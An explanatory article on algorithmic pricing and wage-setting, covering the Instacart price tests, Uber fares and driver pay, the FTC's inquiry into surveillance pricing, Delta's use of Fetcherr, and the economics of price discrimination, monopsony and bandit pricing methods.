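# Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Wage-Setting

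## What pricing and pay algorithms are, and the economics behind them

A pricing algorithm is a computational procedure that uses data to set or recommend a price. It may be as simple as a rule to stay one cent below a rival, or as elaborate as a statistical model of millions of past sales. Airlines, grocers, landlords and ride-hailing companies use them. Some companies also use algorithmic wage-setting, in which software calculates a pay offer from data about demand, the job or the worker.

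In September 2025, volunteers using Instacart, a US grocery delivery app, added the same goods from the same store to their carts at the same time. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99 for some volunteers and $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79 for others. Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, ran the test with two partners and described it in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Of the 437 participants in five sessions, 193 sent in usable screenshots, which showed more than one price for about three quarters of the items.

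By Instacart's own account, retailers could target offers according to whether a customer was new, how close she was to a competing store, her in-store habits and the weather, and the company could also use age, household income and purchase history in its experiments. Groundwork Collaborative did not show that prices were personalized. It compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and app use and found no meaningful differences, but it could have missed a modest effect because the sample was small and self-selected and the researchers had no shopping histories for the Safeway sessions. Instacart said that it assigned people to price groups at random, without personal data. The company announced the end of the program that December, as Fortune (2025) reported.

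The second case is a pay offer to an Uber driver. In most US cities, the offer shows an amount, a pickup point, a destination and an estimated time, and the driver accepts it or lets it lapse. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists the inputs to the offer, none of which concerns the individual driver. They include the length of the trip, traffic, surge pricing, how busy the destination is, how soon another trip is likely to follow, and past demand and earnings in the area.

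Critics doubt that the list is complete. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company wanted to use drivers' preferences and "behavioural patterns" in "offering the right trip, at the right price, to the right driver". Uber later told Computer Weekly, which had reported the remark, that he meant matching people with trips they like, and that it was "categorically false" to say that personal data helped to set fares (*Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'*). According to CBS News, the law professor Veena Dubal found that companies in the industry collect details of where contractors live, when they work, how much they aim to make and which jobs they tend to refuse. Collecting such data does not prove that companies use it to set pay, and outsiders cannot inspect the formula. In its *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026),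 Uber promises not to personalize prices, but a footnote limits the promise to consumer products, and the pages on drivers have no equivalent.

### Three kinds of data

It is useful to sort algorithmic pricing systems by their inputs, since the prices they produce look much alike on a phone screen. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, sorts the new US state laws the same way.

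Some systems adjust to market conditions such as demand, stock, cost, traffic and the time of day. For example, a ride home costs more when a concert lets out. The usual worry is that the price rises just when people have the fewest alternatives, and that people can't budget for the increase. Companies reply that the higher price brings out more drivers.

Algorithms that use rivals' data raise a different problem because they can weaken competition. A shop can copy competitors' prices from their websites, or several landlords can enter confidential rents into the same provider's tool. If each firm's software reacts immediately to the others' prices, undercutting is no longer profitable, and prices may stay high without any agreement. Employers who share wage data could stop outbidding one another in the same way.

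When a firm uses personal data to set prices or wages, the concern is that it learns the highest price each buyer will pay or the lowest wage each worker will accept. This use of data also raises concerns about privacy and deception, and a postcode or browsing history may act as a proxy for race or poverty.

One product can draw on all three. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, summarized documents from six companies that supply or advise on pricing tools, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The tools could take in sales histories and market conditions, competitors' prices scraped from the web, and profiles of individual customers. In one example, an office-supplies retailer sets each store's prices by looking at a nearby competitor, and its website shows each visitor the prices of the store that seems nearest. Most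 of the examples were hypothetical, and the staff made no finding about what anyone had paid.

The categories overlap slightly. A rider's location is personal data, but Uber needs it to work out distance and local demand. The same coordinates could also be used to guess the rider's income, so the category depends on how the data is used.

### The economic terms

Suppose a shop sells umbrellas that cost it $2 each, and three people want one. Ana would pay up to $10, Ben up to $7 and Carla up to $4. These maximums are their willingness to pay. The $2 is the shop's marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. If Ana buys an umbrella for $7, her consumer surplus is $3, the difference between her willingness to pay and the price.

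The competitive price is the price at which no firm can gain in a single round by changing its own price, given its rivals' prices. If several shops sell identical umbrellas that cost them $2 each, the competitive price is $2, because a rival can undercut any shop that charges more. Where products differ, the competitive price is somewhat above marginal cost. The monopoly price is the most profitable single price for a seller without rivals. Suppose an umbrella shop with no rivals could sell one umbrella at $10 for a profit of $8, two at $7 for a profit of $10, or three at $4 for a profit of $6. It would charge $7. In general, the markup over cost depends on how sharply demand falls as the price rises.

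Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing when the difference does not come from the seller's costs. A cinema's student ticket is an example. In the extreme form, first-degree price discrimination, each buyer pays the most she is willing to pay.

| Umbrella prices | Who buys | Shop's profit | Consumer surplus | Gains nobody gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive: $2 | Ana, Ben, Carla | $0 | $15 | $0 |
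| Monopoly: $7 | Ana, Ben | $10 | $3 | $2 |
| First-degree: $10, $7, $4 | Ana, Ben, Carla | $15 | $0 | $0 |

Similar economics apply in the labor market, where the employer is the buyer. A reservation wage is the lowest pay at which a worker would accept a job or task. A driver who turns down anything under $12 an hour, for example, has a reservation wage of $12. Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay less than a worker's output is worth without losing all its workers. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the example of a company that cuts wages by 10 percent. The competitive model predicts that everyone will eventually leave for a competitor. An employer with monopsony power loses only some of its workers, and how much it can underpay depends on how readily they quit. In *Monopolies Are Not Taking a Fifth of Your Wages*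 (2022), the think tank ITIF writes that a price above marginal cost often indicates market power over buyers, while a wage below the revenue from the worker's added output indicates power over workers.

Suppose a delivery company earns $20 from an hour's work, and three people would do that work for $8, $12 and $17. If it must pay everyone the same, its best wage is $12, at which it hires two people and keeps $16. If it knows each person's reservation wage, the lowest they would accept, and can make separate offers, it hires all three at those wages and keeps $23. This is an extreme case of individualized pay, in which a company uses data about each worker to set different pay for similar work. Dubal (2023), in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, describes the practice as price discrimination applied to workers instead of consumers.

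### Transfers and lost trades

People often say that these systems "extract value", a phrase that can cover both transfers and losses. If the price of umbrellas rises from $2 to $7, Ana and Ben each pay $5 more and the shop receives the extra $10, which is a transfer. Carla values an umbrella at $4, so she no longer buys one. It would have cost $2 to supply, so the $2 gain from her purchase is lost. Economists call this a deadweight loss, and CORE Econ's open textbook chapter *Firms and markets for goods and services* traces it to prices above marginal cost. In labor markets, the loss takes the form of jobs that nobody fills, because an employer with monopsony power limits its hiring to lower wages, as the U.S. Treasury's *State of Labor Market Competition* (2022) explains.

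Extracting value, strictly speaking, means transferring money from buyers or workers to the firm. Lost trade is a separate harm, and one can rise while the other falls. If the umbrella shop switches from a flat $7 to first-degree prices, Ana hands over her $3 of surplus. Carla, who did not buy at $7, gets an umbrella, and the shop makes $2 on it. The total gains from trade rise from $13 to $15, while the buyers' share falls to nothing. Kala (2025) draws the parallel with individualized pay and cites a proof by the economist Hal Varian that first-degree price discrimination is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no one could do better without someone else doing worse. A price can therefore be efficient and still take money from consumers. Real cases are less clear-cut than this example because actual software only estimates what people will pay, and customers can often go elsewhere.

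Calling a transfer wrong requires some further premise, and people disagree about which. An ordinary price tag also moves surplus to the seller, and Ana's $3 might trouble people less if she were rich and Carla poor. In Novak (2026), *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, George Slover of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, appeals to the idea that everyone should pay the same price for the same goods. Paul Singer, a former Texas consumer-protection official now at a law firm, points to shoppers who save through loyalty programs and objects mainly to uses of data that customers did not expect. The FTC's proposed policy of August 2026, which concerns what the agency can prosecute rather than what is fair, is closer to Singer's view. According to Baker McKenzie's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Framework for Personalized Pricing* (2026), the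 policy does not treat personalized pricing as unlawful in itself and concentrates on disclosure.

### Dynamic and personalized prices

Dynamic pricing changes a price over time with demand, supply or cost, but everyone sees the same price at a given moment. For example, cold water might cost more on a hot day. Personalized pricing uses personal data about a person or small group to set their price. Critics and many statutes call it surveillance pricing.

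Dynamic and personalized pricing are hard to tell apart from outside the company. If two people request the same thing at the same moment and get different prices, the pricing is not purely dynamic, but it may not be personalized either. The seller may be testing prices at random, as Instacart said it was. It is also hard to make two requests at exactly the same moment. In a 2026 test of Uber and Lyft, Consumer Reports found a median difference of 42.4 percent between the lowest and highest groups of prices on the same route. Uber answered that inputs unrelated to the rider fluctuate continuously, and both companies denied personalizing base fares.

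That denial does not cover discounts. Uber may use personal data to offer promotions to certain riders, such as those who have been away for a while. The discounted fare is a personalized price even if the original fare was not, and a loyal rider without a coupon pays more for the same trip. FTC staff gave a similar hypothetical example of a pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway.

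Legislators have made the terminology more confusing. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026), in force since October 1, defines "dynamic pricing" as a personalized price, one specific to a consumer and based on that consumer's personal data. An earlier version of the bill dealt with prices that vary within a business day, but the legislature rewrote the definition and kept the term. The Act's definition therefore excludes a surge that affects all customers alike, which is the textbook case of dynamic pricing.

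### From airline seats to language models

Airlines were the first to do this on a large scale. After the United States deregulated fares in 1978, carriers had to decide how many seats to sell cheaply in advance and how many to hold for business travelers who book late. Their revenue-management systems built on a rule published in 1972 by Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC. Under this rule, an airline sells a cheap seat now if its fare is at least the full fare multiplied by the chance of selling that seat at full fare later. With fares of $100 and $300, the airline holds the seat back when that chance is better than one in three. The software worked from booking records and didn't need to know who the passengers were, because conditions such as advance purchase separated business travelers from those seeking cheap fares.

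Online shops made it easy to watch rivals' prices and try out new ones. In 2000 Amazon showed customers different prices for the same DVDs, said the differences were random, and refunded those who had paid more. Sellers on its marketplace later adopted repricing programs that track competitors automatically. In 2011 one bookseller's program kept its price for a biology book about flies just below a rival's, while the rival's program kept its price about 27 percent above the first seller's. Together, the two programs raised the book's price to more than $23 million.

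Ride-hailing extended algorithmic pricing to workers' pay. Uber's dynamic pricing began in Boston in 2012. By 2016, the company told Fortune (2016), riders were agreeing to a fare in advance while drivers still earned a rate per mile and minute. Upfront offers for drivers followed in some US cities in 2021, according to Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025). In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that since dynamic pricing reached London in early 2023, the rider's price and the driver's pay have varied independently, so the take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps, changes from trip to trip. A platform that can vary the two separately can, at least in principle, take surplus from both the rider and the driver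 on the same trip.

Language models are the newest of these algorithms, and researchers began having them set prices in simulated markets around 2024. Earlier systems needed engineers to choose the inputs and define the objective, but a shop owner can give a general-purpose model sales records, competitors' price lists and customer files, and ask it in plain English to raise profits.

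## How an algorithm sets a price from demand data and personal data

Suppose a shop buys phone chargers for $10 each and sells 100 a week at $15. Whether $15 is a good price depends on how many chargers the shop would sell at $14 or $20. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which unit sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If e is 3, raising the price by 1 percent reduces unit sales by about 3 percent.

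### From past sales to a price

Ganti, Sustik and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing* (2018). They ran it on a large shopping site as engineers at Walmart Labs. The software collects an item's past prices and sales, fits a demand model to them, calculates the best price under that model and applies it for a few days. It then repeats these steps with the new sales added.

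They assume in their model that e is the same at every price. On that assumption, the charger shop would sell about 75 chargers a week at $16.50, a 10 percent increase in price, if e is 3 and about 83 if e is 2.

The most profitable price comes from a trade-off. Call the price p and the marginal cost c. Raising the price by 1 percent brings in an extra 1 percent of p on every charger sold, but it loses e percent of the sales, each of which would have earned p − c. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal, so p = e(p − c). Solving for p gives the markup rule:

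p = c·e/(e − 1)

With c = 10 and e = 3, the best price is 10 × 3/2 = $15. With e = 2, it is 10 × 2/1 = $20. The less buyers react to the price, the more the shop should charge, even if its costs stay the same.

| Elasticity | Sales at $15 | Profit at $15 | Sales at $20 | Profit at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 3 | 100 | $500 | 42 | $420 |
| e = 2 | 100 | $500 | 56 | $560 |

The rule fails if e is 1 or less, because every further price increase would then raise profit. Commercial software therefore works within limits. In the system that Ganti and colleagues describe, the limits included a minimum and maximum price for each item, a cap on daily changes, a minimum margin across a group of items, and the prices of other online retailers. The system maximized revenue, not profit. With a constant elasticity above 1, revenue keeps growing as the price falls, so a limit such as the minimum margin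 has to stop the software from cutting prices too far.

### Price experiments and bandits

Estimating e is the hard part. In the charger example, an elasticity of 3 instead of 2 changes sales at $16.50 by eight a week, but a shop that sells about 80 items a week can easily sell nine more or nine fewer by chance. More weeks of data help only if the price has varied. On the Walmart engineers' site, many items had sold at fewer than five different prices in recent months.

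Old sales records can also mislead. If the shop raised its price during a music festival, when more people needed chargers, the records show a high price alongside high sales, and the software may wrongly estimate that price hardly affects charger sales. A randomized price experiment avoids this problem because the seller picks at random which days, stores or shoppers get the higher price. Any difference in sales then comes from either the price or chance.

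Price experiments cost money because some of the prices tested will be bad. Bandit methods are designed to limit that cost. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", who has to find out which pays best while playing them. A simple bandit method charges the best price found so far most of the time and a random one occasionally.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is less wasteful. Suppose the charger shop starts with a 60 percent probability that e = 3 and a 40 percent probability that e = 2. Each week the software draws one of the two values at random, using the current probabilities, and charges the price that would be best if that value were true. Say it draws 2 and charges $20. Expected sales at that price are 42 if e is 3 and 56 if e is 2, and the shop sells 55. The software then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a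 probability in light of evidence. If customers arrive independently of one another, the probability that e = 2 rises to about 80 percent. The next week the software is twice as likely to charge $20 as it was before.

Software that always set the price from its best estimate of e would have charged $15 every week. Expected sales at that price are 100 under both values of e, so the software would never have collected the data needed to correct its estimate. Economists call this incomplete learning, and to avoid it Ganti and colleagues added random draws to a system that had none.

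The engineers tried the new version for about five weeks on two groups of products, one of roughly 19,000 items and one of roughly 5,000. Each day, 20 to 30 percent of the items under Thompson sampling changed price. On days when the method was in use, revenue per item rose in the smaller group and fell in the larger one, where the method earned less at first and caught up about halfway through. Neither result is very firm, because the engineers compared each item with its own revenue in the previous 30 days, so a seasonal change in demand could account for some of the difference.

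### From the average buyer to a particular one

In the examples so far, everyone pays the same price at a given moment. Now suppose the charger shop has two groups of customers, one with an elasticity of 3 and the other with 2, and each group buys 100 chargers a week at $15. The most profitable single price is just under $17, which earns the shop about $1,026 a week. If the shop can tell the groups apart, it charges the first group $15 and the second $20 and makes about $1,063, nearly 4 percent more.

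A seller can't observe a person's elasticity directly, because one visit shows only whether she bought at the price she saw. The software instead shows different prices to many people, records their traits, and estimates how the response to price varies with those traits. It then assigns a new visitor the estimate for people who resemble her. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) gives a version of Thompson sampling that does this. Before each sale, the algorithm takes in a list of features, draws a set of weights that turn the features into a demand curve, and picks the price that earns the most on that curve. The mathematics is the same whether the features describe the weather or the shopper.

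In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) used a randomized price experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter (named in an earlier version, Dubé and Misra 2017) to set personalized prices with machine learning, then tested them on real customers. Moving from the company's existing price to the best single price raised profit by 55 percent, and personalization added an expected 19 percent on top of that. Most of the gain came from experimenting with the price, which required no personal data.

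The companies whose documents FTC staff summarized in January 2025 could use a shopper's location, device type, browser, language settings, and purchase and loyalty history. Some tools also recorded how far a shopper scrolled or whether they highlighted a product's name with the mouse. The companies could merge this data into a profile linked to a browser cookie or an email address, and add information from data brokers. Software might treat someone who sorts products from lowest to highest price as sensitive to price. In one of the staff's examples, a shopper who chooses fast delivery for infant formula might be a rushed parent, and therefore less sensitive to price.

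The seller can deliver a personal price in several ways. The charger shop could show two list prices, or it could show everyone $20 and send a $5 coupon to the customers it thinks are price-sensitive. It could also vary a delivery or service fee. Changing the order of search results has a similar effect. In another FTC example, a site that has profiled someone as a new parent puts higher-priced baby thermometers on her first page of results. Each thermometer costs the same for everybody, so comparing prices item by item would show no difference.

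These examples show what the tools can do. The six companies had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing shops and hardware stores, but some of the companies disputed that their tools set individual prices. Several told the FTC that their products increased revenue by 2 to 5 percent, but these are the vendors' own claims. The agency's press release said that location and browsing history "can be frequently used" to target people with different prices, but the staff summaries don't measure how often this happens. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the agency's chairman, objected to the early release and pointed out that the staff had not yet established the effects on prices.

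### The Instacart price tests

Instacart's experiments are much better documented because outsiders could see the prices. The company bought Eversight, a maker of price-testing software, in 2022 and advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 percent. It told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

In the September 2025 test, Groundwork Collaborative, working with Consumer Reports and the media organization More Perfect Union, guided volunteers on video calls as they filled a cart in the app with 18 to 20 specified items. To rule out differences in location, one group did this together in a conference room, and the results were the same. Where an item had more than one price, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. For whole baskets, the gap between the cheapest and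 the most expensive was 4 to 8 percent, depending on the store.

Most volunteers fell into groups that saw identical prices for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, there were seven such groups. Age, income and the other traits didn't predict who paid more. Both findings fit Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to test groups at random, but they would also fit a system that sorted people by a trait the researchers didn't measure.

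The study's best-known number, a cost of about $1,200 a year for a family of four, is less well supported than the price gaps themselves. It is 7 percent of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it was in the highest-priced group every week, and only compared with a family that was always in the lowest-priced group. The volunteers' screenshots came from a single session, so they can't show whether anyone stayed in the same group.

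It is also unclear whether the tests raised prices overall. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62 percent of the volunteers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of four prices. Instacart said that most customers see the "standard price". If the standard price was $4.89, the other shoppers were getting discounts, but if it was lower, most of the volunteers were paying extra.

Instacart described the tests as a way for retailers, who "set and control their prices", to learn what matters to customers. But Target told Groundwork Collaborative that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

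Instacart ended all item price tests on December 22, 2025. Retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on the app, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had already told the researchers that brands may use behavioral data to decide on discounts. The volunteers' screenshots recorded sale prices but no service fees, so the researchers could not tell whether fees varied from person to person.

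### Airlines and AI fares

Airlines have also adopted new pricing software, but much less is publicly known about it. Delta announced in November 2024 that Fetcherr, an Israeli startup, was managing 1 percent of its domestic schedule, according to AJC's *Delta counters AI pricing backlash, insists it hasn't ever used personal data* (2025). By the following summer the share was about 3 percent, and Delta planned to reach 20 percent of its domestic network by the end of 2025, according to The Star's *Delta Air assures US lawmakers it will not personalize fares using AI* (2025). That July, three Democratic senators warned Delta in a letter, published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), that fares would rise to each consumer's "pain point".

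Delta (2025) replied that it had never used, and did not plan to use, personal data to set individual fares. It said Fetcherr's tool uses aggregated data to forecast demand for each route and flight, then recommends raising or lowering fares, and Delta's analysts review the recommendations. Delta publicly files its fares with rules, such as how early the passenger must book, and anyone who meets the rules can buy the ticket without signing in. If this is accurate, the tool is a faster version of the revenue management that airlines have used for decades.

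The senators' suspicion came partly from the companies' marketing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a since-deleted Fetcherr blog post that described "a truly personalized offer" based on past purchases and a customer's lifetime value. The post described what Fetcherr could sell to its several airline clients, which may differ from what Delta bought. In *Gallego Statement on Delta's Response to His Letter on AI-Based Pricing*, Senator Ruben Gallego welcomed Delta's denial but asked why its president had told investors that the company wanted to "get you the right offer in your hand at the right time".

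In December 2026 eight plaintiffs sued Delta, Fetcherr and Sabre, another technology supplier, in federal court in Georgia. They allege that Delta feeds customers' profiles to the two suppliers, whose software then decides which fares and offers each person sees (Novak, 2026, *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing*). Delta denied the allegations. It had said in its 2025 letter that it shared no personal information with Fetcherr, and company records could settle whether that is true. The passages Novak quotes cover what data Delta collects and where it goes, but none describes two people who saw different fares for the same seat.

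Like Delta, the airlines' trade group denies that airlines use surveillance pricing. Its head told a House hearing in June 2026 that the group would support a ban on the practice (Maharishi, 2026, *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, to explain how they use personal data in pricing (Wenk, 2026, *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*).

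### Hard cases

Some common pricing practices, such as random price tests, are neither dynamic nor personalized. A random price test can still be a step toward personalized prices, because a seller that records who saw which price can later estimate a price elasticity for each kind of customer.

Student discounts use personal data and follow the markup rule, since students usually react more to price. They seem harmless because the cinema posts the terms and the student chooses to show her card. Students are also a large group, so the discount is a borderline case of personalized pricing. If the cinema's app guessed from her browsing that she was a student and lowered her price without telling her, that would be personalized pricing, even though she paid the same as with the card.

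Location is harder to classify. Two branches of a shop can charge different prices without personalizing them, because everyone who walks in pays the shelf price. A website that detects a visitor's location and shows her the nearest branch's prices uses personal data, but only to choose between prices open to everyone, and she can get the other price by going to the other branch. She has no such option if the site infers her income from her home postcode and raises the price wherever she shops. The same markup rule applies in all these cases, because a rival across the street and a tight budget both raise e.

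Surge pricing becomes personalized if the increase depends on facts about the rider. A well-known allegation is that Uber charges riders more when their phone batteries are low. In 2016 Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, said in a radio interview that riders were more likely to accept surge prices when their batteries were low. The app had access to the battery level so that it could save power when necessary, but Chen said that Uber did not use this information to set prices.

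In 2023 a Belgian newspaper, *La Dernière Heure*, requested the same trip in Brussels on two iPhones. Uber quoted €17.56 on the phone with 12 percent of its battery left and €16.60 on the one with 84 percent. Uber again denied that battery level affected its fares. A 6 percent gap between two phones is poor evidence that it does, because Consumer Reports' 2026 comparison of Uber and Lyft found much larger differences on the same route with no known link to batteries. A proper test would require many simultaneous ride requests from many phones, with battery levels assigned at random.

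## Who gains and who loses when prices are personalized

Critics expect customers to lose when a company with good data on them sets a separate price for each. They argue that the seller can estimate how much each person would pay and has enough market power to charge that much, while buyers can neither resell the product to one another nor find it cheaper elsewhere. The seller would therefore take the surplus that buyers would have kept under a single price.

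If all of this is true, the conclusion follows. But in practice, sellers have to guess, rivals make counteroffers, and customers shop around. Fairly small changes to an example can turn the buyers' loss into a gain.

### How much the seller knows

A shop with no rivals sells an item that costs it $1. Five people want one each, and they would pay up to $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. If the shop has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $6. It sells three items for a profit of $15, and the buyers keep a surplus of $6. If the shop knows what each person would pay and charges exactly that, it sells five items, makes a profit of $25 and leaves the buyers with no surplus.

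As with the umbrellas, $6 of the extra $10 in profit is a transfer from people who would have bought anyway, and the other $4 comes from the two extra sales.

A seller with rougher data can only sort people into groups:

| What the shop can tell | Prices | Sales | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $6 for everyone | 3 | $15 | $6 |
| The top three from the bottom two | $6 and $4 | 4 | $18 | $6 |
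| The top two, the next two and the last | $8, $4 and $2 | 5 | $21 | $4 |
| Each person's willingness to pay | $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 | 5 | $25 | $0 |

With two groups, the shop earns $3 more and no buyer is worse off. With three groups, the two buyers willing to pay the most each pay $2 more than the single price, and the buyer willing to pay $6 gets the item for $4.

Real sellers seem to be far from the bottom row. In their study of ZipRecruiter, Dubé and Misra estimated that personal prices based on 133 variables would earn only 30 percent of what a perfectly informed seller could make. *Optimal Price Targeting*, a study of discounts aimed at supermarket shoppers, found that using purchase histories raised profits a lot, while using demographics hardly raised them at all. Compared with giving everyone the same coupon, the machine-learning methods it tested ranged from lowering profits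 by 30.7 percent to raising them by 14.9 percent.

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues that uncertain sellers price below their best guess of what a customer would pay, because too high a price loses the sale. This holds for the shop's top three customers, who would pay $8 on average. If the shop can't tell them apart, it charges them all $6. But the argument doesn't hold for the other two customers. If the shop can't tell them apart, it charges $4, and the person who would pay $2 goes without.

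### When sorting buyers lowers prices

With four buyers who would pay $10, $10, $4 and $3, and a cost that is still $1, the best single price becomes $10, which earns the shop $18 and leaves the two people who buy with no surplus. If the shop learns to separate these two from the others, it still charges them $10. It charges the other two $3, because two sales at that price earn $4, while one sale at $4 would earn $3. The shop's profit rises to $22, the person who would have paid $4 keeps $1, and nobody pays more than before.

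Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out everything that sorting can do when there is only one seller. Write u for consumer surplus and π for profit. Let π\* be the profit from the best single price and w\* the total gains from trade if everyone who values the item above its cost buys it. However the seller sorts its customers, three limits apply:

u ≥ 0, π ≥ π\*, u + π ≤ w\*

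Consumer surplus can't be negative because nobody has to buy. Profit can't fall below π\* because the seller could ignore the groups and charge everyone the same. The two together can't exceed w\*, the total gains available. The theorem also proves the more surprising converse, that every combination within these limits results from some way of sorting the buyers. In a large market with buyers in the same proportions as the first example, π\* is $15 and w\* is $25 for every five people. Consumer surplus is $6 under the single price, and sorting could leave it anywhere from $0 to $10.

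Reaching the upper end requires grouping buyers with low valuations with just enough buyers with high ones. Suppose an item costs nothing to make, and two people would pay $1 for it, two would pay $2 and two would pay $3. The best single price is $2, which gives a profit of $8 and a consumer surplus of $2. Now put both $1 buyers in a group with one $2 buyer and one $3 buyer. The seller earns $4 from this group at a price of either $1 or $2, so it loses nothing by charging $1. The remaining two people pay $2. Everyone buys, profit is still $8, and consumer surplus doubles to $4.

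No seller would pay for this sorting, because it doesn't raise the seller's profit. The sorting also charges identical people different prices, since one of the $3 buyers pays $1 and the other pays $2. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might release data to sellers in this way if it wanted to benefit consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators. A seller that chose its own groups would aim for the $25 profit instead.

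The regulator would also have to know the demand curve. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, Tekdir (2026) asks what can happen when the regulator knows only the range of buyers' valuations. If valuations can fall anywhere from zero to some maximum and the item costs nothing to make, average consumer surplus cannot exceed about 37 percent of that maximum (the maximum divided by e, the base of natural logarithms). The market that reaches this limit has a single price and no sorting of buyers.

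All of these results concern a product of fixed quality. If a monopolist can also offer different qualities to different groups, every way of sorting consumers into groups may harm them. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2026), in *Screening and Segmenting*, found that under mild conditions this happens if and only if demand is sufficiently more elastic than supply.

### Competition for the same customer

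Competition between firms can reverse this result. The best-known case comes from a 1988 paper by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, which is the starting point for *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024).

In a simple example, two coffee shops stand at opposite ends of a mile-long street. Customers are spread evenly along it, and each buys one coffee and minds walking a mile as much as paying an extra $1. If each shop must charge all its customers the same price, both end up charging $1 above cost. A shop could win more customers with a lower price, but it would also have to give the discount to neighbors who would have come anyway.

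If the shops can see where each customer lives, they can offer each one a different price. A customer who lives a quarter of a mile from the first shop and three quarters of a mile from the second values the first shop's coffee 50 cents more. The second shop will go as low as its cost to win her, so the first can charge her at most 50 cents above cost. Someone in the middle of the street pays no markup, and only people living right next to a shop pay the full $1 markup. The average markup falls from $1 to 50 cents, so the customers gain and the shops lose.

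The result that nobody pays more depends on customers being evenly spaced. If they cluster in the middle, where they are easiest to win over, the single price is lower. With twice as many people per yard at the midpoint as under even spacing, and steadily fewer toward the ends, the single price is 50 cents above cost. Personalized prices average about 33 cents above cost, but people within a quarter of a mile of either shop pay more than they would at the single price.

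Rhodes and Zhou extend this to any number of firms and find that the effect on consumers depends on how many people buy. If everyone would buy something when each firm charges everyone the same price, personalized prices raise total consumer surplus, given a standard condition on how tastes are distributed. If costs are high or there are few firms, so that many people buy nothing, personalized prices can raise profits and hurt consumers. One reason is that some customers then find only one of the products worth its cost, so no rival can make them a useful counteroffer and the firm can charge them what a monopolist would.

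In the same model, consumers can be worse off when only some firms have the data to personalize prices than when all or none do. This gives a regulator a reason to make a data-rich company share its data or to stop it from personalizing. In the model of *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025), rivals with similar algorithms are more likely to pick the same price for a customer, and consumer welfare falls. But in the simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* (Xu, Zhang and Zhao, 2024), where sellers' programs learn by trial and error, very detailed data about buyers made high prices harder to sustain and reduced the industry's profits.

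Competition helps only customers who can compare offers. At ZipRecruiter, employers had to complete a registration form to see any price, and if an employer misdescribed a job to get a lower price, the site would match it with worse candidates. To look price-sensitive, a supermarket shopper would have to keep buying brands she likes less. She could resell groceries to a neighbor who gets higher prices, but hardly anyone would bother, and a taxi ride can't be resold. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), a laboratory-style study of how buyers react, concludes that rules on transparency and control need to be combined with consumer education, and that either without the other could make consumers worse off.

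### The ZipRecruiter experiment

ZipRecruiter sells employers access to job applicants. In 2015 it charged small firms $99 a month. From late August to late September that year, Dubé and Misra had the site quote each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced sign-ups by only about a quarter. The researchers used these responses and what each customer had entered on the registration form, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits on offer, to calculate a best price for each customer.

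The best single price was $327. Personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277, and 63 percent of customers would have been charged less than $327. Compared with the single price, personal prices raised expected profit by 19 percent, or about $8 per prospective customer, and cut consumer surplus by 25 percent, from about $95 to $71. Buyers lost roughly three times what the company gained, so the total gains from trade shrank, unlike in the five-buyer example. This can happen when estimates are imperfect, because a customer who would have bought at a lower price doesn't sign up if the quote is too high.

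A second experiment that autumn tested the prices on new customers. The site quoted them $99, $249 or a personal price capped at $499. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59, respectively. Personal prices brought in 10 percent more revenue than the $249 price, though a gap of that size could still be chance (p = 0.069). The experiment could not measure consumer surplus directly, because nobody sees what a customer would have been willing to pay. The surplus estimates come from the demand model, which predicted sign-ups and revenue well.

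With personal prices capped at $499, consumer surplus was only 2 percent lower than at a uniform price of $327, and profit was still 8 percent higher. Most of the harm without the cap came from a few very high quotes, which the company's managers had said they were unlikely to charge.

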